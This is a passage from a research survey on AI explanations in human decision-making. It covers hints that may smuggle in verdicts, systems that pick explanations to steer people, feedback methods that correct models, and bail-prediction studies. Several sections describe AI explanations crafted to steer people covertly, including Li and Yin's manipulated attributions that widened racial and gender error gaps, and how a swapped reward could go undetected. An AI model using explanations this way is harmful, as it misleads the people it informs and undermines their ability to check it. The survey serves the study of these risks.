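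The direction of the hints may explain nearly all of HD-RL's success on AI-written texts. In the data-collection stage, people judged these texts correctly 65.3% of the time when the hints suggested AI and 37.3% when they suggested a human. If the HD-RL hints had the same effects, accuracy would be 0.814 × 65.3 + 0.186 × 37.3 = 60.1%, close to the observed 60.8%. This calculation is rough because the hints and texts were different and the direction was not randomly assigned.

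The objective does not prevent this, because it rewards hints whenever the reader model predicts that people will answer correctly, whether by examining the evidence or by picking up the writer's opinion. A language model that can identify AI-written text can therefore get a high reward by working out the answer and choosing adjectives that suggest it. When Qwen 3.6 was trained to identify such text itself, it was right 85.6% of the time, far more often than people given any kind of hint.

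However, a hint that points to the right answer may be good evidence rather than a disguised verdict. A highlighted line that gives Einstein's birthplace implies an answer, but the reader can check it. The "carefully balanced" hint is harder to check, because people write balanced disclaimers too. It could still have taught readers a real pattern in AI writing, but the experiment does not show whether it did.

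### What does the person add?

Shu and colleagues also used Qwen 3.6 as a simulated participant. Given the same texts and hints as the people in the data-collection stage, it was right 76.4% of the time, while they were right 51.3% of the time. The team suggests that the model could already recognise the signs of AI writing and so needed less help. This would explain why training on its decisions worked less well than training on people's, since hints that are enough for an expert reader may not help a novice.

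It is also unclear why a person should make the decision at all. If the only aim is to label posts correctly, using the language model's own answer would take less work and be more accurate than having it write hints for people who then label 63.8% of posts correctly. People may still need to make the final decision for legal or ethical reasons, or because they know something the model does not, but neither reason applied here. The volunteers had no information of their own beyond the post, and without hints they did no better than chance, so they had little knowledge to contribute. If they were mostly following a verdict implied by the hints, they were not an independent check on the model either.

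A stronger test of guidance would use a task on which people and models make different mistakes. It would also vary the parts of the hints separately. For example, a neutral hint might say "Look at the sentence about the scholarship" without describing it as calculated or emotional. The two interpretations make different predictions:

| Test | If the hints are guidance | If they are a hidden verdict |
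| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral hints about the same passages | Most of the improvement remains | Most of it disappears |
| Hints with their quotations removed, and no post | People do little better than chance | People do almost as well as with the post |
| Hints that suggest the wrong answer | People often notice and reject them | People follow them and do worse than without hints |
| New posts without hints, after practice with them | People keep some of the improvement | Accuracy falls back to about 50% |

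The experiment would also need a group that sees only the language model's verdict, and the test after practice would need a comparison group that had practised without hints. The cases with wrong hints matter most for oversight because they would show whether people can still catch the model's mistakes. An average over mostly correct hints can hide this.

### Training without a model of the reader

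*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) did compare trained explanations with a plain verdict. The method trains a language model to point out facts that an existing recommendation doesn't reflect. It applies the value-of-information calculation described earlier, but starts from the information the recommendation already gives the decision-maker.

For example, suppose a program that has seen only a patient's chest X-ray estimates a 40% risk of heart dysfunction. The best guess is then that the patient is healthy. But among past patients with the same score, suppose 60% of those whose written report mentioned fluid around the lungs had the condition. Mentioning the fluid changes the best guess and raises the chance of being right for such patients from 40% to 60%. If only 45% of those patients had the condition, the best guess would stay the same, so mentioning the fluid would earn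 no reward on its own. A feature can therefore predict disease well and still earn no reward, because the recommendation already reflects it.

Guo and colleagues estimate these probabilities from past cases and give no reward for findings absent from the text. Four of the five had taken a related approach in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2026), which introduced a feature attribution that highlights information a person could add to their own.

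In the *ComplLLM* experiment, 232 people each judged whether the last reply in 28 online conversations was toxic. They always saw the conversation and a recommendation, which was the verdict of one demographic group of human raters. The correct answer was the majority verdict of all the raters. Each participant judged seven conversations with each kind of help:

| Additional help | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
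| None | 49.8% |
| Findings chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| An AI system's verdict, without reasons | 48.2% |
| ComplLLM findings, each with a short quotation and explanation | 60.9% |

The plain verdict didn't help people, though it should have if they had only wanted an answer to copy. This is some evidence that explanations can do more than deliver a verdict. But a ComplLLM finding such as "promotes violence" also implies that the reply is toxic, and people may find a verdict more persuasive when it comes with a reason.

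The low scores are also puzzling. Across the dataset, the recommendation on the screen was right 84.7% of the time, so someone who always copied it would normally have beaten every group in the experiment. Combining it with the findings could raise accuracy to 87.8%. Either the sample contained unusually many wrong recommendations, or people mostly ignored the recommendations. The findings improved people's judgements, but possibly by less than always following the recommendation would have.

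ComplLLM does not predict how readers will react, so it cannot learn during training to exploit their habits, but it also cannot learn which findings they will understand or use. In interviews about six heart cases, two physicians thought most of the findings made medical sense. One noticed that the system had missed a patient's history of heart problems, which a doctor relying on its list might also have missed.

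### Learning to guide

A little before these systems appeared, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini proposed training a model to help people without deciding for them, in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (2023). This was an alternative to "learning to defer", in which a machine decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They objected that people may trust the machine's decisions too much and get no help with the cases it passes on, which are often the hardest. Under learning to guide, the machine describes what is relevant in every case and the person always decides.

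The SLOG algorithm starts with a model that writes descriptions of X-rays. An expert scores some of these descriptions for usefulness, and a second model learns to predict the scores. SLOG then trains the first model to write descriptions with high predicted scores, while a penalty keeps the descriptions close to ordinary medical reports. SLOG resembles HD-RL but uses predicted usefulness in place of predicted decisions.

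The first experiment tested only whether a model could predict the scores, which the team had calculated from existing reports instead of asking experts. The typical error was 0.1828, and the paper gives the variance of the scores as 0.1817. If 0.1817 is actually the standard deviation, predicting the average score every time would have worked just as well.

In the later paper, *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models* (2024), the scores measure the quality of the decisions that follow from a description. A team can calculate the scores by comparing an expert's decisions with known answers, or ask a second expert to rate those decisions. This brings the target much closer to HD-RL's. Banerjee and colleagues report promising results on chest X-rays and on computer-generated pictures of simple objects. They also warn that the descriptions may contain false statements,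 and suggest filtering out those for which the model's uncertainty is high.

Banerjee and colleagues argue that their approach prevents people from over-trusting the machine's decisions, since the machine doesn't make any. This claim is too strong, because a description of signs of pneumonia in an X-ray is close to a diagnosis, and a tired doctor could accept it as readily as a recommendation.

### Choosing explanations to steer people

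Other researchers have explicitly aimed to steer people's decisions. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, built a system called X-Selector for a simulated stock market. Participants saw a forecast of a share's price, and the system could add any combination of three heat maps and six written reasons, giving 2⁹ = 512 possible selections. For each selection, X-Selector predicted how many shares the person would buy or sell. It then showed the one predicted to bring the person closest to the trade an AI system had chosen, without revealing that trade.

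The researchers compare this to libertarian paternalism, which means influencing people's choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They tested X-Selector in a period when the forecasts were 75% accurate and one when they were 33.3% accurate, no better than chance among three options. In the accurate period, people's trades followed the AI system's more closely with X-Selector, and they generally ended up with more money than people who saw every explanation or only those for the most likely forecast. In the inaccurate period, X-Selector brought people no closer to the AI system's trades, and they did worse than people who saw every explanation.

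These results are tentative because only 39 and 35 people completed the two versions, and the comparison groups came from an earlier experiment. The predictions of people's trades were also only moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.43. The inaccurate period illustrates how X-Selector differs from HD-RL. X-Selector succeeds when people agree with the AI system, even when it is wrong, while HD-RL is rewarded in training when people reach the known right answer. The difference is smaller once the systems are in use, because HD-RL must then rely on its own analysis of each new text and can also steer people towards its mistakes.

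### The same models can steer people wrongly

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used models of human behaviour both to help people and to mislead them. They first recorded how 272 people responded to an AI system's recommendations and feature attributions when predicting income or reoffending, or detecting biased or toxic text. For each task, they then trained a small neural network on these records to predict people's decisions, which it did with 65% to 79% accuracy.

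The researchers then picked a target decision for each case and searched for an attribution that would lead people to it. The search started from random scores and adjusted them step by step until the network predicted the target decision or the search reached its limit. The only constraint was that the scores, added together, had to support the AI system's recommendation. The search did not use the system's inner workings, so the resulting explanation did not describe how the system had reached its recommendation.

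In the harmful version, the targets depended on group membership. On the income task, the explanations were meant to make people predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women. On the reoffending task, the targets were "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "will not reoffend" for white ones. New participants saw either these explanations or ordinary feature attributions, and both groups of participants saw the same recommendations. On both tasks, the manipulated explanations significantly widened the gap between the demographic groups' rates of false positives (wrong predictions of a high income or a new offence). On the biased-text task, they widened the gap in false negatives between texts with Democratic and Republican leanings. The effect on the toxic-text task was weaker and could be due to chance.

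In the helpful version, the targets came from a method that combines people's independent judgements with the AI system's predictions and is usually more accurate than either alone. The explanations improved people's accuracy on three of the four tasks, but not on toxic text, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated the helpful, harmful and ordinary explanations about equally for transparency, usefulness and trust. The researchers did not ask them directly whether anything looked suspicious, so some might have spotted the manipulation if warned. But a company or regulator would not have detected the harmful version from user ratings.

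The same change would be easy to make in HD-RL. Someone could replace the right answer in its reward with any other target and train hints towards that target. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare people's decisions with and without the hints, separately for each affected group.

Such training relies mainly on records of how people respond to explanations. Li and Yin therefore urge developers to protect these records. Shu and colleagues have released theirs so that other researchers can build on the method. The release also makes it easier to study how such explanations might mislead people.

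## How does human feedback on decisions and explanations correct a model?

A model can reach the right answer for a reason that will later fail. Suppose a program learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand. The program can score well by relying only on the ground. A person who marks its answers right or wrong will approve almost all of them, and the program will still label a cow on a beach as a camel. A heat map that highlights the grass would reveal the problem, but to fix it the person needs a way to tell the program that the grass doesn't matter.

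HD-RL uses people's decisions to improve the explanations they see, while explanatory interactive learning uses people's corrections of explanations to improve the model being explained.

### The learning loop

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced this kind of learning along with a method called CAIPI, which repeats five steps:

1. The program picks an unlabelled case, usually one it is unsure about.
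2. It predicts the answer and produces a feature attribution.
3. A person checks both.
4. The person corrects a wrong answer. If the answer is right but the reasons are wrong, the person marks the parts of the input that should not have counted.
5. The program adds this feedback to its training data, trains again and picks another case.

A program that identifies a cow by the grass around it is right for the wrong reasons, a situation that CAIPI adds to those covered by older methods. In ordinary active learning, people label the cases that a program selects, but they don't see its predictions or its reasons. When a prediction is wrong, people using CAIPI give only the correct label, on the assumption that the reasons must be wrong too. This is a simplification, since a program could base its answer on the animal and still mistake a cow for a camel.

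The attributions come from LIME, a widely used explanation program. LIME removes different parts of an input, such as words or patches of an image, and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, and the largest weights show which parts mattered most. The removals are random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same prediction. Teso and Kersting therefore ran LIME ten times per case and kept the parts that came up most often.

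### Correcting with extra examples

For each part of a case that the person marks as irrelevant, CAIPI creates several new training examples by copying the case, keeping its label and replacing the marked part. If the person marks the grass in a picture of a cow, the copies show the same cow in front of random backgrounds, all labelled "cow". If the person marks three parts and CAIPI makes five copies for each, it produces 15 new examples.

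A small calculation shows why this works. Reduce each photograph to two numbers: *x*₁ is 1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and *x*₂ is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. A model adds them up as *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and gives "cow" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Two models with different weights can agree on every typical photograph:

| | Relies mainly on the ground | Relies on the animal |
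| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Probability of "cow" for a cow on grass | 95% | 95% |
| Probability of "cow" for a cow on sand | 27% | 95% |

Both models have a log loss of 0.05 on the photograph of the cow on grass, so training on it favors neither. If CAIPI adds a copy with sand instead of grass, the first model's loss on that copy is 1.31 and the second's is still 0.05. Retraining therefore shifts weight from the ground to the animal. Because CAIPI changes only the training data, it can work with any type of model.

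### Penalising the wrong reasons

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, changes the training objective instead of the data. The person's marks become a table *A*, in which *A*ₙ𝒹 is 1 if feature *d* of example *n* should not matter and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises the sum of three terms:

- **Right answers:** Σₙ Σₖ −*y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ
- **Right reasons:** *λ*₁ Σₙ Σ𝒹 ( *A*ₙ𝒹 · ∂/∂*x*ₙ𝒹 Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ )²
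- **Small parameters:** *λ*₂ Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ²

Here *y*ₙₖ is 1 if *k* is the correct class for example *n*, *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class *k*, and the *θ*ᵢ are the model's parameters. The first term is the usual log loss. The second contains the input gradient, which measures how much the log-probabilities change when feature *d* changes slightly. This term grows when the model is sensitive to a feature the person has marked. The third discourages large parameters, and the two *λ*s weight the second and third terms.

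In the cow example, the gradient for the ground works out as (1 − 2*p*) × *w*₂, where *p* is the probability of "cow". For a cow on grass, *p* is 0.953:

- The model that relies on the ground has a gradient of −0.905 × 2 = −1.81, which gives 3.28 when squared. If *λ*₁ is 0.01, its loss rises from 0.0486 to 0.0814.
- The model that relies on the animal has a gradient of 0, so its loss stays at 0.0486.

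Training now favours the second model without any new photographs, as long as the penalty on wrong reasons is large enough to outweigh the third term. That term favours the first model, because the squared weights add up to 5 in the first model and 9 in the second. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing *λ*₁ so that the first two terms are of similar size.

They considered the opposite approach, requiring large gradients for the features that should matter. But a model that is rightly confident may hardly react to small changes in a relevant feature, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They therefore penalise only the gradients of irrelevant features. A model can still use an irrelevant feature if it improves the answers enough. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) treats the same penalty as a way to pass a user's marks back to a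 model.

Unlike CAIPI's copies, the penalty doesn't enlarge the training set, but it works only for differentiable models. It also accounts only for tiny changes to the input, while CAIPI's copies replace the marked part completely.

### Tests with simulated corrections

Teso and Kersting compared the two methods on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothes in ten classes. They put a small grey patch in one corner of each picture. The patch's shade indicated the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A program marked the patches instead of a person.

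| Correction | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on test pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| One extra copy per picture | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| Three extra copies | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Five extra copies | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

Without corrections, the model scored very well in training but failed on more than half of the test pictures. Both methods recovered most of the lost accuracy. But the simulated user had marked the patch perfectly in every training picture, which would be far too much work for a person.

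In a second simulated test, the effect of corrections also depended on the type of model. Teso and Kersting made small coloured grids that fitted two rules equally well, so labels alone could not show which rule was intended. Corrections steered one classifier, which favours a few important features, towards the intended rule, but had little effect on another, which spreads its weight over many.

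People could mark what a model should look at instead of what it should ignore. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared the two kinds of feedback on similar pictures, again using perfect marks instead of marks made by people. They measured how well the model's heat map overlapped with the garment, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly). The overlap was 0.27 without corrections, 0.44 after training with the garments marked as what to look at, and 0.65 after training with the patches marked as what to ignore.

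However, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 85.2% with marked garments and to 85.5% with marked patches. Hagos and colleagues think the better heat maps are worth this loss, but better heat maps do not by themselves make a model more useful. The uncorrected model's accuracy was already high, so the patches had probably done little harm that feedback could undo.

### How accurately do people correct explanations?

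Real people make mistakes and miss things. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues measured how well 713 people corrected explanations in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a model had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The model was fictitious, and the researchers had placed the boxes.

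In the first experiment, the boxes that people confirmed or moved covered 76% of the face on average. Pesenti and colleagues consider this fairly accurate, but leaving every box alone would have covered 65%. Of the 40 boxes each person saw, 60% were perfectly placed, 20% covered a quarter of the face and 20% missed it completely, which gives an average of 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 25 = 65%. The corrections added only about 11 percentage points because people improved the badly placed boxes but also moved some that were already right.

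The benefit came entirely from the easier photographs, where coverage reached 88%. On the harder ones it was 62%, slightly worse than if people had done nothing. A system that uses such corrections could ask several people about each hard case, or give less weight to corrections where people disagree.

The experiments mainly tested whether the order of cases affects how people use a model. Earlier research had suggested that people who see a model do well at first come to rely on it too much. In the first experiment, the share of well-placed boxes rose from 40% to 80%, fell from 80% to 40% or stayed at 60%, depending on the group. On hard photographs with misplaced boxes, people who had seen many errors early kept slightly less of the model's box (19% of its area, compared with 24% in the other groups). In the second experiment, people worked through two sessions and believed that the model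 had been updated in between. How well the model did in the first session made no clear difference to how much they agreed with it in the second. The order of cases therefore seems to be a smaller problem than their difficulty.

No model learned from these corrections, so the experiments do not show whether the corrections were good enough to help. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) did apply people's feedback to a model in *No Explainability without Accountability*. Their program, trained on only 16 examples, sorted emails by whether they were about hockey or baseball and was right 76.5% of the time. Participants reviewed 20 emails each. Some corrected or confirmed the program's labels, and others named the three words in each email that should matter most.

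The researchers later updated a separate copy of the model with each person's feedback. Labels raised accuracy to 83.6% on average and words raised it to 86.2%, so reasons were somewhat more useful than labels for the same number of emails. But this was an easy case, because the task was simple, nearly everyone knew the right answers, and the model had learned from very little data.

### Do people repeat the model's reasons?

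An explanation may influence the feedback it is meant to prompt. Buck, Knehr and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the AI’s Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, tested this in a randomised online experiment on image classification. All participants saw an AI system's predictions and gave feedback, but only some saw explanations. Participants who saw explanations engaged more with the task and gave reasons closer to the AI's own.

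If an AI's reasons are sound, an explanation may help people notice and describe them. But if the AI identifies a cow by the grass behind it, people who see the grass highlighted may start to think it matters, and their feedback would then reinforce the mistake. People's reasons could become more like the AI's in both cases, so an experiment would also have to compare their reasons with the features that really matter.

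Smith-Renner and colleagues found that explanations had a similar influence on people's choices in the email task. Among people who named important words, 28% of choices matched the program's when they could see its explanation, compared with 21% when they could not. Yet the updated models were about equally accurate either way, differing by less than 0.2 percentage points.

A designer could avoid it by asking for people's own reasons before showing the model's. But people find it easier to react to an explanation than to think of reasons on their own, as the film-review experiments showed. One compromise would be to collect a few unprompted reasons first and then ask for corrections.

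### What giving feedback does to trust

In the email experiment, explanations made people more frustrated with the weak program and less willing to trust it. Among people who saw explanations, 81% said the program was not good enough, compared with 26% of the others. Being able to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. People were less frustrated overall with a better program, which was right 94.4% of the time, and neither explanations nor feedback significantly changed their frustration. However, people trusted the better program less when they had to name important words without seeing an explanation than when they had neither the task nor an explanation.

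Lower trust in a weak program can be appropriate. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions in which a program made identical predictions. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed the program had learned the correct rule. The share rose to 65% when explanations showed that it had, and fell to 12% when they showed that it had not. The students did not correct the program, but their trust rightly depended on the quality of its reasons.

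People's expectations about whether the program would learn were less accurate. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked participants how the weak program would label an email it had previously got wrong. Among those who had given it no feedback, 53% expected it to label the email correctly this time. Some thought it would learn from its mistakes automatically. Developers should therefore tell users whether and when a model learns from them.

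Correcting a model may also change how accurate it seems. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, report three experiments with simulated systems whose accuracy stayed at 80%. In the first, 107 people reviewed boxes around faces in photographs. Some only judged whether the system was right, while others also redrew incorrect boxes. In the other two, 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some could change the program's list of the five most relevant words.

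Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting boxes lowered trust and perceived accuracy, perhaps because people remember errors better after fixing them. Their results support this conclusion only weakly. People who redrew boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse over time, but the differences in trust and estimated accuracy were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the experiment found clearer effects. Whether people believed the system was learning from them made no difference.

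In the textbook experiments, changing the words had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. People also thought the program was improving, whereas people in the photograph experiment thought the system was getting worse. The researchers suggest that fixing an obvious error draws attention to the system's failures, while choosing relevant words feels more like teaching it how you think. But photographs and textbook passages differ in many other ways, such as how long each takes to review. A better test would use the same material throughout and vary only whether the feedback has a single right answer.

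### Agents that learn from preferences

Explanations can also help people train agents, systems that take a series of actions. An agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. For example, someone who sees a driving program brake at a stop sign can say that braking was right and point to the sign as the reason.

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021) built such a system, EXPAND, in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. A trainer labels an action good or bad and marks the objects that matter. EXPAND makes copies of the image with everything else blurred, and trains the agent to value its actions the same way in the copies as in the original. This is close to CAIPI's method. A version that instead penalised the agent for focusing on the wrong parts of the image failed on all five video games the team tried, so a penalty that works for classifying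 pictures may not suit an agent that is still learning to act.

Most of these results came from a program that simulated the trainer. With its feedback, EXPAND needed about 35% less training than other methods on two of the games. In a smaller test, human trainers spent up to 30 minutes teaching an agent to overtake cars. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements when they also marked objects and 2,405 when they didn't, so marking took little extra time. The agent learned more from the judgements with marked objects, but the team ran each method only three times.

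An agent can also explain what information it needs. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a robot arm that learns how to carry a mug of coffee. A person first demonstrates the task but may concentrate on avoiding a laptop and forget to keep the mug away from someone nearby. The robot estimates which features the demonstrations taught well, which they taught poorly and which are irrelevant. It then shows pairs of routes and asks which is better. Before each question, it can name the feature it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on that feature. This is a guided explanation, since it directs attention without recommending an answer.

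The robot scores a route as a weighted sum of its features and has to learn the weights. It assumes that people usually choose the route with the higher score, according to the Bradley–Terry model:

*P*(choose A) = e^*score*(A) / (e^*score*(A) + e^*score*(B))

Suppose route A passes one unit further from the person, and route B passes one unit further from the laptop. If the user gives the person a weight of 1 and the laptop a weight of 2, route A scores 1 and route B scores 2. The probability that she chooses B is e²/(e¹ + e²) = 73%, even though she also wants the robot to stay away from the person. If the robot asks her to consider only the distance from the person, the scores become 1 for A and 0 for B, and the probability that she chooses A is e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 73%. This answer is more direct evidence about the feature the robot had not learned.

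Merker and colleagues combined these explanations with a better starting point for learning. The robot keeps the weights it learned well from the demonstrations, treats those it learned poorly as unknown, and assumes irrelevant weights are close to zero. With simulated users, this starting point alone improved the robot's results by 13.0% over the standard method after five questions. The largest gain, 30.8%, came from one set-up after four questions.

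Twelve people then tried the new and standard starting points, each with and without explanations. After ten questions, the new starting point and the explanations had each significantly improved what the robot learned, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People found the questions easier to answer with explanations but did not clearly prefer having them, and one participant "liked balancing" the features instead.

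The study probably shows explanations at their best, because the researchers told participants which goals to pursue and always named the feature the robot needed to learn. In practice, a robot could misidentify that feature and direct people's attention to the wrong one. When only one feature was poorly taught, explanations helped at first in the simulations, but the robot's results later declined because answers about a single feature do not show how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not yet tested this.

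### Comparing groups of behaviours

Comparing two behaviours at a time is slow, and people normally cannot choose which pairs they see. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dashboard that gives people an overview and lets them compare whole groups. A circular chart on one side shows all the behaviours an agent has tried, with similar ones next to each other. Coloured lines mark the comparisons a person has already made, and grey lines mark suggested new ones where the system is most uncertain. The other side plays videos from the two groups the person has selected. The person can move videos between the groups before choosing the better group.

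One choice between two groups of videos produces several training examples. If the groups contain six and four videos, the system draws six pairs, enough to include every video at least once. Using every possible pair, 24 in this example, often left the agents stuck with mediocre behaviour. The researchers themselves used the dashboard to teach a simulated one-legged robot a double backflip in 34 minutes.

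The dashboard's main performance result comes from simulated users. Kompatscher and colleagues report that, across six tasks, agents trained with the dashboard scored 69.34% higher on average than agents trained with ordinary pairs. They had rescaled the scores so that the middle half of all results spanned a range of 1. The figure therefore seems to be a difference of 0.69 on that scale, not a 69% improvement. In the original scores, the average gain ranged from about 1% on the two simplest tasks to more than sixfold for a two-legged walker, whose results varied widely.

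The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones because they picked groups by the behaviours' true scores. This assumes that people can judge quality accurately by looking through the chart. When simulated users compared groups suggested by the system, without exploring the chart, the results did not differ significantly from those of either of the other two methods, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from exploring the chart and how much from comparing groups.

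Human experts supplied 86.7% more preferences with the dashboard than with pairwise comparisons, partly because the system counts one choice between groups as several preferences. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a news article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), reports "up to 60%" better performance when people trained the agents. The corresponding claim in the research paper's summary is based on simulation, so the 60% is not good evidence of what real users would achieve. FCAI also reports that people found the dashboard more efficient and useful than ordinary comparisons, but harder to use.

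### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

Feedback can make an agent worse, for example by fixing its behaviour in one situation and spoiling it in others. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people could recognise this. In the experiment, 280 people watched an agent move around a grid, where it had to collect valuable balls and avoid lava. Over five rounds, they corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then chose the ready-made policy that best matched their corrections. Participants believed they were improving the agent, although they did not retrain it directly.

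After each round, most participants watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. One group compared the policies on the board its members had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no comparison and received every update automatically. Only 65% of its updates improved the agent's average performance across 18 boards, so accepting every update was a poor strategy.

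When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the most contrasting board made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar board. The familiar board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board, but it often gave a false impression of how the agent would do elsewhere. People who saw the most contrasting boards also ended up with better agents than people who saw random boards or no comparison.

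They were not more satisfied, though. All three groups rated the demonstrations similarly, and people who saw the familiar board felt they had a clearer view of how their feedback had changed the agent. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing both boards, so that people can see the effect of their corrections and also check for harm elsewhere.

The system needed each policy's true score to choose the most contrasting board, but with those scores it could simply have kept the better policy. The true score is unknown when an agent is learning someone's personal preferences, so a practical version would have to look for boards where the policies behave most differently. Some of those differences would not matter to the person, so this version might help less than the one in the experiment.

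## Can these methods assess and improve decisions made by people?

In most of the experiments so far, a person judged a machine's output. Researchers can also evaluate a person's decision by comparing it with a model's output. Bail hearings are the best-known example. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, largely by predicting whether he will miss a court date or commit a new offence. A model trained on past cases can make the same prediction.

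One defendant's conduct after release is weak evidence of whether releasing him was a good decision, because a reasonable risk can turn out badly. But across thousands of cases, a model can show whether judges released people who were predictably riskier than some they jailed. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made this comparison with New York City records in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk first could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

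### Outcomes that nobody sees

Such estimates face the selective labels problem, because researchers learn how defendants behave only if a judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing the same problem when he was a student advising a company on small loans. When a loan officer had approved an application that the model would have refused, repayment records showed whether the officer or the model was right. There were no such records for applications that the officer had refused and the model would have approved, because no loan was made.

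Estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved can be badly wrong if researchers assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. Suppose 20 defendants have identical records, and a judge releases 12 of them, of whom 3 offend. At the same rate, 2 of the other 8 would offend. But the judge may have jailed those 8 because they made threats in court that are not in the record. If 6 of them would have offended, a model that recommends releasing them will look much safer than it is.

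Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose two judges each hear 100 cases:

| Who decides | Released | Released defendants who offend or miss court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then the model jails 10 more | 80 | 11 |

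The strict judge jails 10 more people than the lenient one and prevents 4 cases of misconduct. For the last row, the model ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and hypothetically jails the 10 riskiest. The researchers know that 7 of those 10 misbehaved because all of them had been released. With the same number of people in jail, the model's choices leave 11 cases of misconduct, compared with 14 under the strict judge.

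This comparison needs no guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released, but it can only test a model that jails more people than the lenient judge. The lenient judge also chose the first 10 people to jail, so the last row shows what a judge and a model achieve together. If that judge was unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, the comparison makes the model look better than it is.

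### What the comparison leaves open

The judge may have information that the model lacks, such as whether a defendant's family came to court. The comparison accounts for this on average, because if the extra information helped the strict judge choose whom to jail, fewer of the people she released would misbehave. But the comparison cannot show that a particular release was a mistake, because the judge may have had a good reason that nobody recorded.

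A judge may also have aims beyond preventing the outcome the model predicts. A model trained to predict missed court dates does not account for how violent a new offence might be, whether jail would cause someone to lose a job, or whether the burden of detention falls unequally on different racial groups. A judge who weighs these things will look inaccurate when assessed only on missed court dates. Researchers can repeat the analysis with other outcomes, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, but only with recorded ones.

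Judges may also make harsh decisions to protect themselves from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Her results fit the idea that judges take less of the blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation. If so, some of the harshness that a model detects comes from judges' incentives, and better predictions alone would not remove it.

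### When judges overrule a risk score

Many courts now give judges a risk score for each defendant. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city improve on the score when they overrule it. They compared each judge with a rule that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those who have the lowest scores, so that the comparison measures skill rather than leniency.

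Angelova and colleagues used differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes. For example, suppose that judges who release 80% of low-score defendants see 10% of those released misbehave, and judges who release 90% see 11%. Extending a straight line through these points gives an estimate that 12% would misbehave if judges released everyone. They also tried other ways of extending the trend and got similar results.

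On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. But about 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

To find the source of the better judges' advantage, the team then built a second model that imitated each group's release decisions from the recorded information alone. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, which suggests that they used helpful information missing from the records. The weaker judges did worse than their imitations, so whatever else they considered seems to have added errors. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious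 violent offence while on release.

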